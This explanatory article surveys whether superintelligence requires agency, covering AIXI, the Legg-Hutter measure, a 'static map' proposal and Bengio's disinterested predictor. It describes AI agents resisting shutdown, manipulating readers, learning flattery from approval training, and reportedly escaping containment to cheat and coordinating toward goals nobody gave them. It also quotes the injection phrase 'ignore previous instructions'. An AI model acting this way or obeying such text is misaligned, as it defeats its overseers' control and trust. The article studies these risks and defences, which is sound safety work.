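# Non-agentic superintelligence and whether intelligence requires agency

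## What the question means: intelligence, agency and prediction

A non-agentic superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human ability across almost all cognitive tasks while pursuing no aims of its own. It might forecast, explain or answer questions, but it would never choose an output because of its expected effects. An agent selects actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Researchers disagree about whether a system can be highly intelligent without being an agent. Some hold that the most capable possible system could be just a description of the world, or a predictor that outputs probabilities. Others hold that intelligence is skill at reaching outcomes, or that a system can only become intelligent by acting. The answer matters for safety because the best-known arguments that superintelligence would be dangerous are about agents.

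Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain.

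Proposals for a superintelligence without aims usually describe an oracle or a tool AI. An oracle only answers questions. A tool AI computes and presents results, and a human decides whether to act on them. The same program can be both an oracle and a tool AI.

### What an agent adds to a predictor

Mathematics offers a clean version of the contrast. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an idealised predictor. It takes in a sequence of observations and outputs probabilities for the next one. To do so it considers every computable hypothesis about the source of the sequence, gives simple hypotheses more weight than complicated ones, and averages their predictions:

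$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ observations, $\mu$ is one hypothesis, and $\mu(x_{1:n})$ is the probability it assigns to them. $K(\mu)$ is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to state than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. As observations arrive, hypotheses that gave them low probability lose weight. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* gives the main guarantee, which is that the predictions converge on the true probabilities if some computable process generates the sequence. The formula contains no preferences, and Hutter writes that "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it".

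AIXI is Hutter's idealised agent. It keeps Solomonoff's weighted average but makes each hypothesis predict observations given a series of actions, and it treats part of every observation as a number, the reward. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step $n$, on the assumption that it will go on choosing well:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_n}\sum_{x_n}(r_t+\dots+r_n)\;\xi(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

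The formula is easiest to read from the right. The term $\xi$ gives the probability of each possible future under each course of action, and the bracket adds up the reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima then average over the world's possible responses and select the action with the highest expected reward at each step. No computer can run either ideal exactly. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this AIXI's major drawback and constructs a version with limits on time and program length.

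A weather forecaster and a sailor show what the second formula adds. The forecaster only has to estimate the chance of a storm tomorrow, which she puts at 30 per cent. The sailor also needs to know how much each outcome is worth to him, which is not in the forecast. Suppose a calm day at sea is worth 10, a storm at sea is worth −100 and a day in port is worth 0. Sailing then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, so he stays in port. He would sail only if the chance of a storm fell below one in eleven. A lifeboat crew might put to sea because of the same forecast, and no forecast, however accurate, can determine by itself which of them should go.

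So far, the sailor's decision can lead to a loss but does not change the probabilities of different weather. Hutter treats this as a halfway stage, in which the best plan is to make the best choice each day. Planning starts to matter once today's action changes tomorrow's situation. After the sailor leaves port, what he observes next depends on where he has sailed, and a poor day's sailing may be worthwhile if it teaches him the currents. AIXI's formula covers these cases too. AIXI accepts less reward now for more later, and it explores only as far as it expects the knowledge to increase its total reward.

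Hutter's first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), distinguishes sharply between prediction and agency. It treats all problems in which the system's output does not influence the environment, such as classification, as forms of induction, but says that game playing and optimisation cannot be reduced to induction. More recent results make the distinction somewhat less sharp. Genewein and colleagues report that the predictor could in principle do most of the difficult work in AIXI, with explicit planning and decision-making added on top. If this also holds for real systems, a superb predictor already contains most of what is needed for a superb agent.

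### The Legg-Hutter measure

The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They went through definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formula turns that sentence into a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

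- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the intelligence of the agent $\pi$. An agent here is any rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action.
- $\mu$ is now an environment, which receives actions and returns observations and rewards. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect to collect in $\mu$.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the same weight as before, so simple environments count for more.

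AIXI gets the highest possible score. A pure predictor gets no score at all, because it takes no actions and so collects no reward.

In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. A forecaster who gives probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼ for no heads, one head and two heads has made a perfect forecast for fair coins, but earns nothing because a set of probabilities is not a guess. The forecaster also needs a rule for choosing a guess. Always guessing the most likely number wins half the rounds on average, while guessing each number with its forecast probability wins three in eight. The score therefore depends on the rule as well as the prediction.

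Legg and Hutter also describe a complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. A program that models this environment perfectly would get the same reward as one that does nothing.

They built the measure this way because, they argue, intelligence without any objective would be unobservable and have no practical consequence, though they allow that it might exist "in an abstract sense". They also don't count knowledge alone as intelligence. They ask whether a library is intelligent, and they require that knowledge be usable for some purpose.

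The claim about observability is too strong for predictors, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happens. Solomonoff induction even has an optimality result that does not involve reward, which is that it makes the smallest cumulative error averaged over all computable sequences. Not every psychologist included goals in the definition of intelligence, either. Lewis Terman defined it as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", which Legg and Hutter set aside because it only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. Their measure therefore reflects a decision about which kind of intelligence to count, and is not evidence that a predictor cannot be intelligent.

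The word "agent" also has a broader meaning in Legg and Hutter's formula than in most arguments about AI. For them, a program that prints the digits of √e whatever happens is an agent, even though it doesn't choose actions for their expected outcomes. AIXI does choose actions this way, so it is an agent in the fuller sense. Much confusion comes from switching between the two meanings.

The DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, defines the upper limit of intelligence, which it names Universal AI, as AIXI, which is an agent. Genewein and colleagues also write that it is theoretically possible to separate high cognitive capability from agency, and they give oracles as the example. They still expect the most consequential systems to be autonomous agents, because keeping humans in the loop is slow and expensive. The report lists new theoretical frameworks for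 non-agentic advanced AI among its open research problems. These positions are compatible, because a measure of how well things act does not settle how capable something that does not act could be. Solomonoff induction describes the ideal predictor, but it is not a theory of a finite system that learns from limited data and talks to people who respond to what it tells them.

### What makes a system an agent

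Agency comes in degrees. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a scale from a thermostat, which acts to reach a set temperature, to a chess program that plans many moves ahead, to a human who chooses goals and revises them over decades. Mathematicians have not yet settled exactly what increases along this scale.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful breakdown of agency for practical purposes, dividing it into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

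Affordances are the actions open to a system. A system with none would resemble a person with locked-in syndrome, who may think as clearly as ever but cannot act on the world. Few useful AI systems could have no affordances, because even a program on a sealed computer has some influence as long as people read its output.

Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. According to Bengio and colleagues, a classifier that learns only to match its probabilities to the data has no such preference, but a classifier that artificially gives one category double weight does. They say a language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed, but they think that further training on human approval typically makes it so. A system without goals may still know a great deal and speak to millions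 of people, but it does not aim its outputs at any outcome in the world.

Intelligence, the remaining component, covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. An agent whose intelligence is confined to one field is a narrow agent, such as a self-driving car. The car acts and has a destination, but its intelligence is too narrow to plan an escape from human control. Bengio and colleagues think people might be able to operate such agents safely, but worry that the agents could collude.

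In their view, an AI needs all three components (intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances) to cause a catastrophic loss of control, so eliminating any one would deal with most of the risk. Their proposed "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts, lacks goal-directedness and has limited affordances. They treat intelligence as a component of agency, so by their definition a more intelligent agent is also more agentic. The dispute is over whether a system can be fully intelligent without the other two components.

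Ordinary usage allows for intelligence without agency in narrow cases. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) observe that people do not usually regard AlphaFold as an agent, because it only predicts. Chai and Railton still consider agency central to how systems become more intelligent.

Goals and predictions are harder to separate than the three components suggest. Levine describes active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is itself a probability distribution over observations. A person whose distribution is concentrated around a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Levine writes that "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true". When its probabilities don't match the world, a predictor revises them, while an agent acts to change the world. An inspector would have to look for this difference, because checking only whether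 a system contains probabilities or values would not distinguish a predictor from an agent.

### Why aims matter: instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. This thesis, called instrumental convergence, is why the distinction matters. An AI designed to prove theorems and an AI designed to sell shoes would both do better with more computers, and neither could make much progress after someone switched it off. A highly competent agent could therefore be dangerous without malice if its goal leaves out something people care about. Genewein and colleagues think resistance to shutdown has known solutions in theory, but that turning them into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems is still an open challenge.

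The instrumental convergence thesis applies only to systems that have a goal. A system that selects none of its outputs for their effects has no reason to acquire more computers or avoid being switched off. This is the main attraction of non-agentic superintelligence, and it depends on the system really being non-agentic.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about this subject often confuse three questions: whether a non-agentic superintelligence is possible, whether anyone could train one, and whether it would stay non-agentic in use. A sound argument about one of these can be no help in answering the others.

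Solomonoff induction is the natural example to cite for superintelligence without agency, since it predicts superbly and has no goals, but it does not quite settle whether such a system is possible. A superintelligence must outperform large groups of experts at designing drugs and proving theorems, and it is debatable whether a system can solve problems that hard without an internal process that searches for solutions as an agent would. AIXI does not show that intelligence requires agency, because Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence already assumes an agent.

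Training raises difficulties that no ideal formula can remove. Developers adjust a neural network until its errors on a finite body of data are small, but very different internal mechanisms can produce small errors. One of those mechanisms might pursue goals that nobody specified. Recorded data may also improve a predictor only up to a point, and a system may be able to gain some knowledge only by acting and observing the results.

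Even defenders of non-agentic superintelligence concede the most when discussing how it could be used. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could turn their Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. A program could do this by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. The sailor could do the same with a good enough forecaster by asking every hour what a captain bound for Lisbon would do, then doing it. The boat would head for Lisbon without any change to the forecaster itself. Genewein and colleagues see a problem even without such a program. An oracle that answers people in a persistent world already acts on that world through its text, and if its objective is to keep future errors low, it has an incentive to make the future, and the people who ask the questions, easier to predict.

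## The view that superintelligence could be a static description

A superintelligence could avoid an oracle's influence on the world by taking no actions and being only a fixed record of how the world is and could be, which people consult as they would an atlas. The pseudonymous writer ank calls such a record "static place AI" in *All of ank's Comments + Replies*, a page of exchanges on the discussion site LessWrong. Ank presented the idea in 2025 in posts there and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The proposal is one writer's, argued mostly by analogy, and many of the posts drew few readers or more downvotes than upvotes. It is worth examining because it takes the non-agentic view as far as it can go.

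### From a language model to a map of all histories

The argument starts from the fact that a trained language model, when nobody is using it, is a file of numbers that no longer changes. In ank's picture, this file is a geometric shape in which words are points linked by vectors. The physicist Max Tegmark shared a finding that numbers lie along a spiral inside a model, with 11, 21 and 31 directly above 1, and ank suggests showing this to people as a spiral staircase.

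On this view, running the model only traces paths through the shape. A graphics chip calculates which word follows the prompt, then which word follows that, and the shape stays the same. People could therefore walk the paths themselves, choosing each word as the chip does now. In ank's example, a player stands beside a monkey in a game world where arrows lead to related things. The nearest is a pair of chewing lips, so the player steps there and the prompt becomes "monkey chews". A banana is now close by, an apple is further off and an old tyre is on the horizon.

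In the last step, people would enlarge the shape by making a digital copy of Earth and saving every moment of it as a three-dimensional model. Together, these models would form one four-dimensional object, much as a long-exposure photograph holds a year of traffic in a single image. At the limit, the object would be a map of all possible histories from the Big Bang onwards, in which humans are the only agents. They could look up the consequences of a choice before making it, or relive a stretch of history by moving from one frozen moment to the next.

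The main reason ank prefers this to an agent is safety. A superintelligence that is only a shape would, like a statue, have no goals to pursue. A well-behaved superintelligent agent would end up building the map for people anyway, ank argues, so the agent is a dangerous middleman. The post compares today's chatbots to librarians who read out short quotations and keep visitors away from the shelves, whereas the map would open the library to everyone. According to ank, static shapes also cannot feel pain.

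The boldest argument for this view is that a more intelligent system solves the same tasks in fewer steps, so the most intelligent system possible would solve everything in zero steps and would therefore be static. By this reasoning, the answer key to an exam is more intelligent than anyone taking it. But the key takes no steps because someone worked out the answers beforehand, and the argument ignores that work.

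The starting point also proves less than ank needs, because every program is a fixed file until a computer runs it, including a chess program or the software of an autonomous weapon. ank accepts this and proposes an "Intelligence-Agency Equivalence", under which any agent has a static counterpart. But if both agents and non-agents can be static files, the fact that a file is static shows only that nobody has started it.

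### Readers' objections

The LessWrong commenter Milan W asked, "How can a place be useful if it is static?" and pictured a garden with rigid grass and water that does not flow. The reply compared it to a film, whose frames never change even though a viewer who passes through them sees movement. Milan W then restated the idea as a body of knowledge that can reproduce any section of space and time, with all its events computed in advance. ank agreed, which was an important concession because a process must have run to compute those events.

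Another commenter, daijin, asked why anyone would want a simulated planet when a chat window would do. People use chatbots because extracting what they need from dense source texts takes effort, and a library one can walk through leaves that effort to the visitor. The reply was that the motive is safety, which may be a reason to accept the inconvenience but does not reduce it.

A reader on the EA Forum raised events from outside the model, such as a gamma-ray burst or the arrival of aliens, which vastly increase the number of branches. Elsewhere ank concedes a broader problem, which is that an exact simulation of the universe would run no faster than the universe does, so one that began at the Big Bang would need 14 billion years to reach the present. Simpler simulations would be faster, but their forecasts would be uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with a map that shows people all the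 consequences of every choice.

The commenter winstonBosan criticised a later version, in which graphics chips would run models in isolation and release only text or images. The commenter argued that this only rephrased the oracle problem, which is how to get safe answers from a system that may be much more capable than the people who question it. The reply listed further ways of controlling chips, from approving models one by one to destroying the chips, but did not answer the objection.

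### Laplace's demon and the Library of Babel

Complete knowledge of the world and a catalogue of every possibility are both older ideas. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. If it could also analyse all these data, it would know the future as certainly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace gives it no aims or actions, so it is an early picture of a non-agentic superintelligence. However, it is not a static description, because it has to calculate every other moment from the laws of nature and the state of the world at a single moment. It also knows only the history that actually happens, whereas ank's map would include the other possible histories.

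Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" (1941) describes a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages, where each page has 40 lines of about 80 characters from an alphabet of 25 symbols. That makes $25^{1{,}312{,}000}$ books, a number with more than 1.8 million digits. The library includes an accurate history of the future and countless copies of it with mistakes, but nearly all the books are gibberish. Nothing in the library calculates, and the librarians are its only agents, just as humans would be in ank's map.

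Nothing in the library marks which books are true and which are false. A few lines of code could print the entire collection, given enough time and paper, so the collection contains almost no information. The information lies in the choice of a book, and specifying one takes about as many characters as writing it out.

A map of all possible histories would be better than the library, because the laws of nature would rule out the gibberish. But it would still include histories in which different candidates win tomorrow's election, and nothing would mark which history its readers are living in. Someone would have to add probabilities to turn it into a forecast.

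### Whether the map would fit in the universe

The physicist Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) calculates how much information the universe can hold and process. A system with energy $E$ can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ elementary operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter within the cosmic horizon, the boundary of what anyone could have observed so far, over the roughly $10^{10}$ years since the Big Bang. The result is about $10^{120}$ operations.

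The most memory a system can hold, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states available to it. For all the matter in the observable universe, this is about $10^{90}$ bits. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* compares this with the $10^{12}$ bits of a typical hard disk. If gravity can store information too, the total rises to about $10^{120}$ bits, although Lloyd treats that figure as provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

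A fully detailed map of the present moment could therefore need every degree of freedom of every particle, leaving none to make up a reader. No smaller part of the universe could hold the map, because a part with fewer bits has fewer states than the whole, and some different states of the universe would have to share the same map. A map of all possible histories would need far more space. A system of $10^{90}$ bits has $2^{10^{90}}$ distinct states, so even a list of the possible states at a single instant would have vastly more entries than the universe has bits.

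Someone could still map a small region in great detail. The first stage of ank's plan is to map Earth, and ank suggests at one point that recording molecules would be enough. But Earth contains about $10^{50}$ atoms. Lloyd notes that existing quantum computers store a bit in a single nuclear spin. Even at that density, an uncompressed record with one bit per atom would need as many atoms as Earth has, and it would cover only one moment. Any map of Earth that people could build would therefore have to leave out almost everything.

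### A question that no device can answer correctly

Even with unlimited storage, nothing inside the universe could describe it completely. David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proved that no device can correctly infer everything about a universe that contains it. A device here is any physical system that answers a yes-or-no question someone sets it, such as a measuring instrument, a computer or a memory. In Wolpert's main examples, the device also includes the scientist who reads the output. A scientist who cannot decode an encrypted film of a falling tree, for example, cannot use it to observe the fall. The theorem therefore applies to a static map, because someone has to consult the map to get an answer from it.

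Wolpert sets a strict standard for success. To infer some quantity, a device must have a setting for each possible value that makes it answer "Does the quantity have this value?" correctly, in every possible history where it has that setting. The core of the impossibility comes from choosing the device's own answer as the quantity:

1. Set the device to the question "Is your answer to this question no?"
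2. Suppose it answers yes. Then its answer is not no, so yes is wrong.
3. Suppose it answers no. Then its answer is no, so it should have answered yes.

Wolpert writes an answer $Y$ as 1 for yes and −1 for no, so success would require $Y=-Y$, which neither value satisfies. The argument does not depend on chaos, quantum randomness or a shortage of memory. Wolpert's later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that such limits would hold even for devices that compute things no ordinary computer can, or send signals faster than light.

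The theorem rules out a literally complete device but leaves room for one that knows a great deal. A second device might correctly answer the question that defeats the first, though it would have the same blind spot about itself. The proof also doesn't rule out a device that predicts eclipses or the folding of a protein. Wolpert accordingly claims only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense" about predicting the future without error.

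A more practical version of the problem arises when someone reads the map. Suppose the sailor looks up whether he will leave port tomorrow, having decided to do the opposite of whatever he finds. If the map has one entry for tomorrow, that entry will be wrong. A map of all possible histories avoids the contradiction because it includes both outcomes, but it cannot show him which history he is in.

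### Agents and suffering inside a description

A map of history detailed enough to include people and AI systems would describe many agents without containing any, because describing an agent does not create one. Similarly, the printed record of a chess game lists every move, but nothing on the page selects a move or responds if a reader tries a different one.

A static description could still contain everything needed to make an agent. A perfect record of an AI agent includes its program, so anyone who copies and runs that program has the agent. A map of all possible histories would hold the design of every dangerous AI that could exist, along with messages that some of them wrote to influence the map's readers. In ank's plan, visitors take the good things and leave the dangerous ones, and ank accepts that humans could make a static model unsafe. The map's safety then depends on the restraint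 and judgement of every visitor.

The claim about suffering is harder to defend, because ank assumes as an axiom that every agent in the multiverse feels real pain and pleasure, but also holds that static shapes feel nothing. Whether both can be true depends on what experience requires.

Perhaps the right pattern of events is enough for experience. A complete record of a painful life would then contain the pain, and a map of all possible histories would contain every pain that anyone could feel. The way ank pictures time suggests this. It resembles eternalism, the view that past, present and future are equally real, so that the universe is a four-dimensional object that never changes as a whole. If people suffer in such a universe, then a static object can contain suffering.

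Even if experience needs a process, ank's claim that a stored record feels nothing applies at best to a finished record that nobody is using. Producing a record of a life that never happened would mean simulating that life in detail, and if a simulated person can feel, the suffering would occur during the simulation. Visitors who relive the history would start a process again.

### A model that generates descriptions on demand

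A defender of the static view can replace the complete map with a compact model that produces any part of it on request. Language models already work this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of twenty words. A table that gave the next word for each of them would have more entries than the number of bits Lloyd estimates all the matter in the universe could store. A language model fits in a file on a computer and calculates entries as people need them. For the same reason, nobody could walk through a language model quite as ank imagines. The arrows around the monkey depend on all the preceding words, so something has to recalculate them every time the player takes a step.

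This fallback keeps much of the map's appeal. The file stays fixed while people use it, the model need not prefer any outcome in the world, and humans still decide what to ask and what to do about the answer.

A usable model has to approximate, because Lloyd's figures are also the minimum needed to simulate the whole universe accurately on a quantum computer. A short set of physical laws might save a great deal of storage, but the simulation would still take at least $10^{120}$ operations. The model's descriptions are therefore estimates of what is likely.

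It also means giving up the argument that something that does nothing can do no harm, because the model has to run. If it simulated a person or an AI agent in enough detail, the computation would include a process that selects actions. One of ank's rules for agents is to run them only in short bursts that a human starts. Applying that rule here would limit how long the computation lasts, but the model's safety would still depend on what it computes in that time.

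## The view that superintelligence could be a disinterested predictor

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, thinks the right training could make it safe to run a model that generates descriptions on demand. He and his colleagues want to build what they call a disinterested predictor, which would give probabilities for statements about the world but have no stake in which of them come true. Their proposal is the most developed version of the non-agentic view, with a design for the whole system and a strict rule about how to train it.

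### From containing an oracle to training one

Early work on oracles assumed that someone had already built a superintelligence and now had to control it. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to do this. In 2016 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that nobody can guarantee containment. The weak point is that a system with aims of its own could use its answers to manipulate its readers. In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested an oracle that would choose each answer as if nobody would ever read it.

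In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training the system inside the box, in a way that makes it very unlikely to form any preferences. If that worked, the system would have no reason to get out.

They trace unwanted aims to two ordinary steps in making a language model, neither of which requires anyone to specify a goal. The model first learns to imitate human writing, and the people who wrote it often wanted things, including to stay alive. Developers then reward the model for answers that human raters like, which can teach it to flatter. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them.

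In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described their alternative, Scientist AI, without equations. A world model would generate causal theories and weigh them against the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. The 2026 version divides this work somewhat differently and describes it mathematically. A program rewrites the training data, a neural network called the Predictor learns from the result, a second model called the Explainer generates possible hidden facts to consider, and a scaffold of ordinary code controls which answers to release.

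### Rewriting the sources

Written sources mix facts with lies, jokes, orders and mistakes. Before they reach the Predictor, the rewriting program converts them into two kinds of records. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular person or organisation said something, along with the source, venue and date. Most ordinary writing is converted into communication acts.

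One example from Bengio and colleagues is a page on which the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The page would be recorded as the society stating this in 2025, which is true. The claim that the Earth accelerates upwards is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to work out its probability, which should be close to zero because the claim conflicts with most of the other data. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can be used if it is recorded as something Yoshua Bengio said.

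Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, treats every observation as certain. If the rewriting program works correctly, every record is true, so the rule can safely treat it as certain. Rewriting may also weaken a common attack on language models, in which someone hides the words "ignore previous instructions" in a document. The Predictor would receive only a report that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, since an attacker could still target the rewriting program.

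### What the Predictor learns

The Predictor takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and outputs an estimated probability $Q(y\mid x)$. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior:

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,\,D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is the set of $n$ rewritten records, $P_0$ is the prior (the probabilities before any data arrive), and $P_n$ is the posterior (the probabilities afterwards). The prior is over causal models, which are programs that specify how some facts cause others. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short programs, much as Solomonoff induction does. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a whole world, so the neural network approximates it. Its training objective, $J(Q)$, measures error and is zero only when $Q$ matches $P_n$ on every query.

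Each question therefore has exactly one correct output. A chatbot can choose among thousands of acceptable replies, and training can teach it to prefer those that please people. A perfectly trained Predictor would have no such choice, because any departure from the posterior would be an error. A real Predictor would make some errors, and the posterior would not determine which ones.

Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest, meaning that the answer depends on the prior, the data and the kinds of model under consideration, and never on the consequences of giving it. Such an answer can still be wrong, for instance because there is too little data. The Predictor also keeps no memory of earlier questions.

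### A press release and a trial

An invented example shows how this differs from imitation. Suppose that a new drug has a 20 per cent chance of working. Its maker then issues a press release announcing that it works. Makers do this with probability 0.9 if a drug works and 0.6 if it doesn't, so the chance that this one works becomes

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6}=\frac{0.18}{0.66}\approx 27\%$$

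The announcement adds little because makers of useless drugs often announce success too. A trial then gives a positive result, which has a probability of 0.8 if the drug works and 0.05 if it doesn't:

$$\frac{0.27\times0.8}{0.27\times0.8+0.73\times0.05}\approx 86\%$$

A positive trial is 16 times as likely when a drug works as when it doesn't, while a press release is only 1.5 times as likely.

The 0.66 in the first calculation is the overall chance that the maker announces success. A model that had learned to write exactly as drug makers do would therefore announce success 66 per cent of the time before seeing any evidence, although only 20 per cent of such drugs work.

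Repetition causes a similar problem. Suppose ten newspapers reprint the press release, as they would have done whether or not the drug worked. The reprints contain no new evidence, so before the trial the chance should stay at 27 per cent. A reader who mistook them for ten independent announcements would arrive at about 94 per cent. The Predictor can avoid this mistake by using the dates and sources in the rewritten records.

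A language model may well contain a good estimate of whether the drug works, since that would help it predict what later articles report, but it is difficult to get the model to state that estimate. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that telling a language model to make only true statements doesn't guarantee that it will, because human writing includes many examples of people who received the same instruction and then lied or made mistakes. The Predictor has separate queries for "the maker said that the drug works" and "the drug works".

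### Proposing hidden facts

In the example, the hidden fact to consider was obviously whether the drug works. In other cases, the Explainer has to find such facts by proposing statements that nobody has observed but that might account for the records. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals. This gives the Predictor practice at judging claims even in fields where the data contain no direct measurements.

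The same method helps with answering questions. Suppose someone asks whether a second, identical trial of the drug would succeed. The Explainer proposes "the drug works" as the fact that matters, and the system averages over both possibilities:

$$0.86\times0.8+0.14\times0.05\approx 69\%$$

Most real questions depend on many hidden facts, with far too many combinations to check, so the system would sample a few combinations and average the results. Bengio and colleagues say a direct answer from the network is like quick intuition, while an answer that goes through the Explainer is like slow reasoning. To judge a mathematical conjecture, for example, the Explainer could propose a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor could become more confident by checking each step.

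People could also inspect the proposed facts to see what an answer is based on, but this would cover only what the system can express in words. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might contain knowledge that never appears in an explanation, so they regard their design as a partial solution to the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge.

### Releasing or withholding an answer

The scaffold is the only part of the system that communicates with the outside world. It can release the Predictor's answer or return a marker that means "no prediction". To decide, it uses a guardrail, which is the Predictor answering questions about harm. People first describe, in plain language, an event they want to avoid. The guardrail then estimates the probability of that event if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds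 of harm by at least a set threshold.

Suppose the estimated risk of harm is 1 per cent without the answer and 2 per cent with it. The odds of harm then slightly more than double, from 1:99 to 2:98, and their natural logarithm rises by about 0.7. A scaffold with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore withhold the answer.

The system as a whole therefore takes account of consequences, but through a rule that people wrote and can inspect. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe. A doctor who asks whether two drugs interact may harm a patient if the system doesn't answer, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

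### Consequence-invariant training

A rule about training should keep the Predictor disinterested. Developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of the consequences of its released answers, whether those consequences have already happened or developers only predict or want them. The rule covers the training objective, the procedure that updates the network and the choice among saved versions.

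Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, which uses a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. It might swap heads and tails in a fair coin toss next year, along with everything that would follow from each. Write $\sigma Q$ for the predictor that results from relabelling the questions to $Q$ in the same way. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such $\sigma$,

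$$J(\sigma Q)=J(Q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad T(\sigma Q\to\sigma Q')=T(Q\to Q')$$

where $T(Q\to Q')$ is the probability that a given step of training turns the predictor $Q$ into $Q'$. The first equation says that relabelling never changes a predictor's score, and the second that it never changes how training proceeds. Suppose a developer gave extra credit to predictors whose answers somehow led to heads. Swapping the labels would transfer that credit to predictors that led to tails, so the scores would change and the first equation would fail. A score that measures only the distance from the posterior passes, because the posterior treats heads and tails alike.

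The rule excludes much of what developers do to language models after the first stage of training:

| Training method | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding answers that human raters like | No | The signal is the answer's effect on the rater |
| Rewarding an agent for results it achieves in the world | No | The signal is a consequence of its actions |
| Choosing the saved version with the smallest errors after release | No | Released answers may have influenced the events used to measure the errors |
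| Feeding the results of released answers back into the same training run | No | The model's own outputs produce its training signal |
| Predicting the next word in a fixed collection of text | Yes | Nothing the model causes can change the text |
| Predicting what would happen if the system gave a certain answer | Yes | The model learns to forecast an effect and gets no reward for producing it |

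The fifth row shows that consequence-invariance is not enough by itself. A language model in its first stage of training satisfies the rule but can still pick up human drives by imitation, so the design also needs the rewritten data. The rule does allow some uses of reward. For example, a component that decides which database to search could learn from whether its searches made the predictions more accurate.

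Bengio and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the formal definition. It applies only where the prior treats different futures symmetrically. In one of their toy examples, a number moves left or right along a line, partly in response to predictions about it. A predictor with the required symmetry could not steer the number towards +5 from both sides, but it could hold the number at 0, the centre of the symmetry. It is also hard to check from a system's behaviour whether its training met the definition.

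The rule applies to one training run at a time. People may later observe the effects of a released answer and add those observations to the data for the next run. The Predictor's answers could then shape what its successors learn, even though no run rewards answers for having that effect.

### The case for accuracy

The safety argument matters little unless the Predictor is also useful. Bengio and colleagues argue that training towards the posterior should also make its answers accurate, largely because facts are a compact way to explain what people write. If a compound has some property, that one fact explains laboratory reports, patents and textbook entries in many languages, whereas a model without it would have to explain each text separately. The researchers therefore expect facts to be central to the best explanations of the data. But a widespread false belief could explain the same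 texts just as compactly, so the argument is strongest where measurements also bear on the claim.

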